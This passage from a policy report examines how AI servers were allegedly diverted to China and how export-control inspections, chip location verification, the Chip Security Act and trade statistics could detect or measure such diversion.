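The U.S. Department of Justice published photographs of some of the non-working dummy servers that the defendants allegedly set up for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. Some of the same dummies reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates to December.

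Before the officials arrived, Willy Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. They then put the dummies back in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express reports that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. One of the defendants also posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment.

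Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the claims against the other two men remain allegations. The Justice Department described the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say how the officer rated the visit.

If the indictment is accurate, an inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend several checks that would have been more likely to find the problem. The company should give the inspector, in advance, the names and credentials of everyone who will attend, and the inspector should compare them with the people in the room. A call to the law firm might then have exposed the supposed assistant. Inspectors should also check the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

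Switching a server on is the most useful of these checks, because a shell with no working chips cannot start. However, someone could still put a genuine chip's serial number on a different machine. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers to screen the stock, then verifying the identity of some of the running chips with a secret cryptographic key stored inside them. If a warehouse does not have enough power or cooling for this, the inspector could choose a few servers and have them tested at a data centre.

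Company-1 was supposed to be using the servers, so finding them in storage was itself a warning sign. A company may have to store equipment while it waits for a building, but an inspector who found large numbers of servers still in boxes should have asked when and where they would be used.

### How many machines to test

An inspector can't switch on every server at a large site, but can learn a good deal by testing a random sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of the servers are fake. The chance that 59 servers chosen at random are all genuine is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. Testing 59 servers therefore gives the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

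More generally, if a share *p* of the servers is false and the inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false server is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The total number of servers has little effect on this chance unless it is small. The inspector needs 57 tests instead of 59 for a stock of 1,000, and 45 for a stock of 100.

This assumes that the test always recognises a false server. If it recognises only half of them, *p* in the formula falls by half and the inspector needs about twice as many tests.

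| Share of servers that are false | Tests needed for a 95% chance, if the test never misses | Tests needed if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Inspecting more machines does not help if the test gives the same result for a working server and a dummy. Reading stickers has this flaw, because someone can transfer them from real servers to dummies. In the warehouse that prosecutors describe, most or all of the machines on show were dummies, so switching on a handful would almost certainly have revealed the deception.

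The inspector also has to choose the sample herself from the whole stock. If the host leads her to a convenient rack, or keeps some of the servers at a site she doesn't visit, the arithmetic no longer applies. Choosing at random from a complete list would solve this, but BIS may not have one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's licence and shipping records show what a company has received over time, not what it holds now, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS did require such logs from preapproved data centres under the programme it abolished in November 2026.

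An inspection can find nothing wrong and still miss a large diversion. If an inspector tests 59 of 10,000 servers and all of them pass, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent are false. But 5 per cent is 500 servers, worth about $140 million at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid. To rule out a 1 per cent loss with the same confidence, she would need to test 299 servers, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

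### Officers, money and sites

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to do this work. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 took place after shipment, and export control officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of the total. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that was typical of the year, each officer made about 135 checks, or two to three a week, often in several countries. An officer with that schedule can look at a machine and ask some questions, but can't spend days testing servers.

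According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the number of officers has since grown to 25, and BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise it to more than 65. The request is for $450 million, up from $235 million in 2026, and would also pay for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

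That article also describes 1,077 new positions, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 only as the number of positions requested. The figure is more likely to be the planned total, because GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024 and the two articles itemise 425 additions.

BIS's enforcement arm would get much of the money. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* puts its fiscal year 2025 budget at $87 million, while Torres Trade Law says the request would raise it from $122 million to $301 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. More inspections would produce still more leads, so extra officers abroad would be of limited use without people at home to follow them up. GAO has also criticised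 BIS for planning its staffing one budget at a time. The bureau's last bureau-wide workforce plan dates from 2016.

The number of visits AI chips would require is hard to estimate because nobody has published a full list of the sites that hold them. Erich Grunewald's proposal for private auditors assumes about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. That comes to 840 a year, nearly half the number of checks BIS made in 2025 on all the goods it controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools. If buyers in the countries of concern held two million chips, inspecting them at that rate would take 1,680 visits a year, nearly as many as BIS made in total.

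AI servers are easier to inspect than most controlled goods because they are expensive and concentrated in fewer places. An inspector tracing microcontrollers through Dubai would have to visit many small traders to account for a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. The sales to Company-1 were worth about $2.5 billion, so a few thorough visits to its warehouses could have covered more value than hundreds of ordinary checks. BIS would probably gain more by spending several days at the largest risky buyers than by making more short visits.

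BIS's statistics may encourage quick checks over thorough ones. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains that Congress now requires BIS to report on end-use checks every year. The number of checks is easy to report, but a week spent testing servers in Malaysia would count as one check, the same as an hour in an office. The inspector general found that BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improved compliance.

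### Video inspections and returned chips

Remote inspection would save travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, the data centre installs fixed cameras that inspectors can watch. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while an inspector asks to see a particular rack or to have a server opened. An inspector could make several such visits in a day without leaving the embassy.

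Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, uses them to watch nuclear material and houses them in containers that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch stands for testing missile engines. The cameras stayed in place for long periods, so they could show whether something had moved between inspections.

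A live video is easier to fake than a room full of servers, particularly now that AI can generate convincing footage in real time. Inspectors can make faking harder by using cameras that cryptographically sign their recordings and by asking for unexpected actions during the call. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as moderately effective and visits in person as highly effective. Like a visit that relies on labels, a video can also fail to reveal that a server doesn't work. The inspector would still need to see the machine run, and preferably to have its chips prove their identity.

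Cameras also cover only the places where somebody has agreed to put them. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A diverter could likewise keep one legitimate, monitored data centre while sending other purchases to China. Inspectors would notice this only if they compared what they saw with the company's total purchases.

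Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send in chips for inspection, instead of having inspectors travel to the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. An owner whose chips were in China would have trouble getting them back in time, and a missed deadline would lead to an investigation or a visit.

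This would deal with the main problem in the dummy-server case, because the inspectors could test a chip properly on their own equipment. The sampling arithmetic is the same, so if 5 per cent of the chips were missing, 59 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective, although nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

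They also expect the burden on owners to be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or roughly five chips. This comparison somewhat understates the burden, because fifty-nine requests would be far more than five and removing a chip interrupts the other seven in a typical server. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements, but someone would have to buy and store them.

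Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with someone else's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Before making any requests, BIS would need a registry showing which company holds each chip, and foreign resellers would have to report their sales to keep it accurate. Some of the resellers' governments may be unwilling to require this reporting.

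## Verifying a chip's location from a distance

A BIS officer abroad can make only two or three checks a week, but a chip that is running and connected to a network can provide evidence of its location many times a day without a visit. The most developed method is delay-based verification, which measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a computer at a known location. Nvidia already offers software that can estimate where its chips are, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for AI chips sent abroad.

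### Distance from the speed of light

The computer at the known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows that this particular chip produced the reply. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old reply from somewhere closer to the server.

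The server also measures the round-trip time, *t*. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed, *c*, is about 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Each millisecond therefore allows a distance of at most 150 km. Most internet traffic goes through glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, so a more realistic estimate is 100 km per millisecond. Some connections are faster than ordinary fibre, so only the 150 km figure is a physical limit.

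Mainland China, including the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point. If a chip sends a signed reply to a server in Singapore in under 13 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. A data centre in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor should be able to reply that quickly. A reply after 4 milliseconds would put the chip within 600 km of the server, and probably within 400 km.

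A slower reply by itself leaves the chip's location uncertain. A chip that takes 18 milliseconds to reply could be up to 2,700 km away, in southern China, or in Johor with a congested connection. The time the chip spends computing its signature also adds to the delay. Such delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so the server's operator can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

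The server also has to be close enough to the chip's declared location. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a signal would take about 14 milliseconds to travel there and back, even through a perfectly straight fibre cable. A data centre whose chips really were in Thailand, as declared, would fail the Singapore test every time and would need a nearer server.

| Server in | Approximate distance to mainland China | Reply time that rules out mainland China | Fastest likely reply from there over ordinary fibre |
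|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | Under 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | Under 5 ms | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | Under 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

The method works much less well in Hanoi, where signing alone could take all the time allowed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users near a restricted country's border may need unusually accurate checks. It describes how to combine measurements from several servers. Each measurement gives a circle containing the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

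*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision of this method as relatively low. The method is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it probably wouldn't detect a local company reselling its servers to an unapproved user in the same city.

Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

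### Tests, costs and timing

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. According to Transformer, it used servers rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a network of landmarks would not need new buildings or special equipment. The test shows that the exchange works, but neither account gives its accuracy in locating the chips, which leaves unclear how often an honest data centre would pass.

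Google may have much more experience with the idea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing Reuters, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them against theft. This is easier than enforcing export controls, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

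The cost estimates differ, but all are low. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the total at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure assumed several dozen landmark servers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

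At that price, 40 servers would use up the entire first estimate in a year, so that estimate must also assume cheaper servers. The disagreement hardly matters to a buyer, because if the network covered a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would add only $12.50 to the annual cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Estimates of the time needed vary more. The Institute has suggested that chip designers could roll out the software in as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. That report also raises doubts about whether the H100 is secure enough against the reloading of older firmware (the basic software built into the chip). If it isn't, the most trustworthy checks may require newer chips.

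### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a program called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help data centres monitor the condition of their chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the operator installs open-source software that sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip* reports that Nvidia's tracking software estimates locations from this data and network delays.

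The program supports three generations of chip, but it cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the third, Hopper, and the program doesn't support the older A100. Its evidence is therefore weakest for many of the chips in recent American prosecutions.

The software was voluntary for most customers, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips.

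On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering "some" overseas providers. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips affected or say what would happen to a company that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

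The requirement also leaves out many possible diverters. Company-1, the pass-through buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly said its servers were for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. At the price Greg Lui allegedly paid for H100 servers, Company-1 could have bought about 70,000 chips with its $2.5 billion.

Nvidia has also not explained how the software will establish location during an audit. A signed reply that reaches a nearby landmark server quickly enough is strong evidence, much stronger than a location reported by the customer's own computer, because the customer controls that computer.

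Even so, the software could help BIS count chips. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 3,000 have ever connected, BIS would know which company to visit and roughly how many chips to ask about.

### Chips that do not answer

Delay-based checks begin only when someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A chip in a crate can't sign anything, so the checks can't detect a diversion while it is happening. This is a serious gap, since in the alleged Super Micro scheme the servers went to China without Company-1 ever using them. The checks would have shown only that the chips hadn't come online, and Company-1 could have replied that its data centre wasn't ready.

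A rule could deal with that excuse by giving buyers a fixed period after delivery to connect their chips or show them to an inspector. Some legitimate data centres deliberately have no outside connection, usually for security, so they would need inspections.

Chips also stop replying for reasons other than diversion. Data centres replace faulty chips every year, and others go offline during repairs or network faults. A few missing replies are therefore normal, but several hundred from the same customer would justify a visit.

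If someone extracted the key that a chip uses to sign its answers, another machine could answer in its place. The landmark servers have to be secure too, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a particular site and placing many servers near the riskiest countries, so that a false answer would have to agree with several independent measurements.

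The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports mandatory checks, concedes that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be. But it argues that a large data centre would have to keep up the deception for thousands of chips at once. This argument is reasonable for large sites but less reassuring about someone moving a few dozen chips at a time.

*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in the trade journal Semiconductor Engineering, describes a different approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly check that they are still together. Once an inspector has seen the whole group, a thief can't remove part of it undetected. However, the checks wouldn't detect someone moving the entire group, and Company-1 allegedly forwarded very large numbers of servers.

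None of these methods can identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, each method would correctly place the chips in Malaysia, so location checks can't enforce BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

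By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already allowed companies to rely on inspections or certificates instead of location signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised bill in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

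Huizenga's amendment has looser requirements than the earlier texts discussed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a chip's status can't be confirmed | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
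| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Adopting the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. The department would propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. It could accept four kinds of mechanism:

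- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
- signed replies to a landmark server
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that the chips have not been diverted

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If Commerce decided that inspections and company statements were enough, the Act might produce no delay-based checks. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a diverter might have time to prepare. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown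 University, found location signals to be the cheapest of the main options. That should make Commerce more likely to choose them.

The June text would let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and require sellers to supply the information. Such a record would give inspectors the complete list they need to choose a random sample, but the department would not have to create it. The requirements seem to apply only to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect, so they would do little about chips already in China.

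The bill took an indirect route through Congress. Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version the following week, on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Leaders of both chambers then had to negotiate a joint text.

Support for adding chip controls grew in November because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for suspected diversion. He returned 11 days later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

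On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the joint defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Bloomberg reporter Eastland. They said the bill had changed little. Congress had not enacted it by 5 December. That day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*, the defence secretary was still urging Congress to approve the military budget, and a group of senators wanted unrelated provisions on Israel removed from the package.

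The Act will probably pass, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century. But the White House often seeks changes at this stage, and last year Nvidia helped get a different chip measure removed. If the president signs the package this month with the June deadlines intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### More exports, or fewer customers

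Supporters argue that verification could allow the United States to sell more chips. Officials who can't tell where chips go after delivery have to restrict whole countries, as BIS now does with Malaysia and Singapore. If a Malaysian data centre could show that its chips were still there, BIS would have less reason to delay the centre's next order.

The June text offers only limited support for this argument. The Secretary's report to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible controls on chips that have security mechanisms, but the Secretary could choose to make none, and BIS would not have to relax any licence requirements. Foreign buyers would bear the burden of verification immediately but might never get looser controls.

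The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The year before, it and other trade groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The June text partly meets that request by requiring the department to study the options before imposing any.

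The claim that chip tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend. Foster, a former particle physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Seventeen days after that report, Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds.

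The criticism that location verification is untested is fairer. A demonstration on some H100s, or a system inside Google, does not show how a worldwide network would perform when some chip owners are trying to deceive it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also makes this point and warns that location methods can be brittle. But a check doesn't have to catch every diverter to be useful, particularly if it costs only a few dollars a chip. Commerce could start with the riskiest buyers and measure how often honest buyers fail the check.

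The same centre compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let the US government decrypt telephone calls. Only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is weak for delay-based checks, which reveal roughly where a chip is but not the data it is processing. Still, any new software that communicates externally can contain mistakes that attackers exploit. The bill's drafters evidently recognise this risk, since the later studies must cover whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

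China's government questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after American politicians proposed tracking them. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors (hidden ways in) and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely. Nvidia worries that other foreign customers will share China's doubts. If they do, some may prefer Huawei's chips, although these are slower and harder to obtain in large numbers.

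The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill prohibits kill switches. That is an overstatement, because the June text says only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require them. The same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A customer in Malaysia can be confident that this bill would not force Nvidia to install a kill switch, but a later law or regulation could.

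Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to check its licence before connecting. This could make a diverted chip useless to its new owner, which no location check can do. But foreign buyers would have good reason to fear that the US government could refuse to renew their licences.

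## Measuring how much gets through

A government deciding whether to hire more inspectors or relax its licensing rules needs to know the total amount of diversion. Seizures and prosecutions reveal only individual shipments, so researchers estimate the rest. For Russia, they have mostly used trade statistics, because Western governments restricted thousands of products at once in 2022 and several of Russia's neighbours publish customs figures. For AI chips, they have mostly counted the known cases and tried to estimate how many others there are.

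### Two records of one shipment

When goods cross a border lawfully, one country's customs service records them leaving and another's records them arriving. Economists call comparing the two records mirror statistics. The records rarely match. Import figures are usually a little higher because they include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. A steady gap therefore means little, but a sudden change in it that mainly affects controlled goods needs an explanation.

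In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) compared the exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan that EU countries and Britain reported with the imports that those two countries recorded. For every $100 of certain engine parts that the exporters reported, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded $95 of imports in 2021 and $17 in 2022. If the 2021 ratio had held, they would have recorded another $78 in 2022, so about four-fifths of the expected imports were missing.

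The parts may never have reached either country. Goods travelling overland from the EU to Central Asia can pass through Russia, and the EU did not restrict this transit in 2022. An exporter could truthfully record a sale to Kyrgyzstan while the goods stayed in Russia.

Careless record-keeping could also produce a gap, so the economists checked unsanctioned goods. In 2022, the ratio of recorded imports to exports fell by about 15 percentage points for those goods, but by about 50 points for sanctioned ones. Between March and December, about $0.8 billion of sanctioned goods went missing on the way to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan.

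Mirror statistics miss goods that arrive in the declared destination and then continue to Russia. To find them, researchers look for a transit country whose imports jump as direct trade with the embargoed country falls. EU and British exports of one class of car to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose from less than $20 million to $286 million in the months after the sanctions, while exports to Russia fell by $424 million. The substitution ratio, which is the increase of at least $266 million divided by the fall, is about 63 per cent.

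A high ratio does not prove that the same goods went on to Russia. For one category of computers, exports to the three neighbours rose by $115 million while exports to Russia fell by $49 million, a ratio of about 235 per cent. Some of the extra machines may have stayed in Kazakhstan, or replaced computers that Russia used to buy from other countries.

### Russia since 2022

To separate diversion from ordinary changes in trade, Chupilkin and colleagues combined three comparisons: exports before and after the sanctions, exports to Russia or its neighbours and to the rest of the world, and exports of sanctioned goods and other goods. A general boom in Kazakhstan would raise imports of both sanctioned and other goods, so it would not by itself look like diversion. The data covered monthly trade from January 2017 to December 2022, and 2,182 of the product codes were at least partly under EU sanctions.

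EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell about 80 per cent more steeply than exports of other goods. Their exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose about 30 per cent more than exports of other goods. These three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia also grew much faster than their other exports there. Trade in sanctioned and other goods had followed similar trends until March 2022, so the later divergence is unlikely to be a coincidence.

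Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries rose by $4.3 billion between March and December 2022, less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. But in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the additional Western imports were worth 8 to 11 per cent of annual GDP, which gave their governments a strong reason not to restrict the trade.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study, extended the period to the end of 2023. Trade through the three countries still offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' effect. About half the additional exports from the EU and Britain never appeared in the destination's import records.

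The 10 per cent figure leaves out other routes. Turkey's exports to Russia dipped in the spring of 2022 and then reached a record, while China's recovered and expanded to include many new kinds of product. These supply lines took about two to four months to develop. A defence lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) described Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as typical stops for American goods on their way to Russia or China.

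The sanctions look much less effective when measured by Russia's imports from all countries. Gerut cites a US Senate report that found Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods for military production between January and October 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks "battlefield goods" of the kinds found in Russian weapons, calculated that these imports were only about 10 per cent below their pre-war level. Its count includes goods made in China and Western-brand goods made in Asia, which the EBRD study's 10 per cent figure largely excludes. Western countries could therefore have stopped most of their direct trade while Russia replaced most of the goods its weapons factories need.

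Import values also depend on prices. If Russia paid 20 per cent more for each item, a 10 per cent fall in value would mean a 25 per cent fall in quantity. Chupilkin and colleagues found that unit values (the value of a shipment divided by its quantity) rose substantially for products exported to Russia directly or through its neighbours. The increase probably reflects higher costs and middlemen's profits, but unit values also rise when buyers switch to more expensive models.

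Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in recovered Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them of American origin, according to Gerut. The count shows that Russia obtained the parts, but not when, or how many it obtained in total. A manufacturer may have bought some of them lawfully before the war.

### What the EU changed

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, which made it harder to divert such goods there on the way to Kyrgyzstan. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to ban sales of selected goods to a named third country, as a last resort. The European Commission first proposed using this power in 2026, for exports of machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan.

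Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have also had to include a clause in their contracts forbidding re-export to Russia. An exporter can cite the clause to cancel later deliveries, and an honest buyer can cite it to refuse a Russian customer. But the exporter can act on a breach only after finding out about it, and a company set up to supply Russia has little to lose by signing.

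The EBRD economists' data end before the clause took effect, so they can't show whether it worked. More recent evidence is discouraging but weaker. A study by a Washington research group, reported in Odessa Journal, found that flows of capacitors, transceivers, ball bearings and machine tools from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased significantly in 2025. The EU measures had evidently not closed the Central Asian route, though the flows might have been larger without them.

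### Servers from Malaysia

A jump in imports is weaker evidence of diversion for AI servers than for cars in Kyrgyzstan. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, notes that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia surged in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls. But Malaysia's data-centre boom could also explain much of the increase.

Mirror statistics are more useful here. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. At the price the California reseller Greg Lui allegedly paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,000 servers containing roughly 90,000 chips.

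In the Russian case, exporters recorded goods that importers did not. Here the importer's figure is larger, which fits smugglers' incentives. They have to hide unlicensed shipments from Malaysian and American officials, but they have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips in China.

Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, and the figures support no stronger conclusion. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the next destination they know about. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. The server category also includes machines without restricted chips.

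Individual customs records can help separate these cases. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and each unit cost $264,108. That is far too much for a chassis and close to the price of an H100 server in the American prosecutions. The total implies about 42 units.

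Searches for such records find only a fraction of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

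Some of the documents were also suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that a Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total value C4ADS found. Some high-value shipments had round-number valuations and no recorded weight or freight cost, so even this small total may be inaccurate.

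### The CNAS estimate

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling (CNAS 2025). Erich Grunewald, who also proposed the private auditors described earlier, and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS relied mainly on press reports and advertisements on Chinese websites. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. Taken literally, the advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

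The model multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI later used similar inputs of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Intermediate values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips a year, which is close to the published median.

The sales per seller are the least certain input, because the upper value is almost 60 times the lower one. A broker might advertise chips he only hopes to obtain, or the same chips might appear in several listings, but a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise. CNAS itself called the stock data patchy and probably unreliable.

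### ChinaTalk and Epoch AI

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from the CNAS median for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025. It measured computing power in H100-equivalents, which rate a chip by how many calculations it can perform compared with Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as about a third of one.

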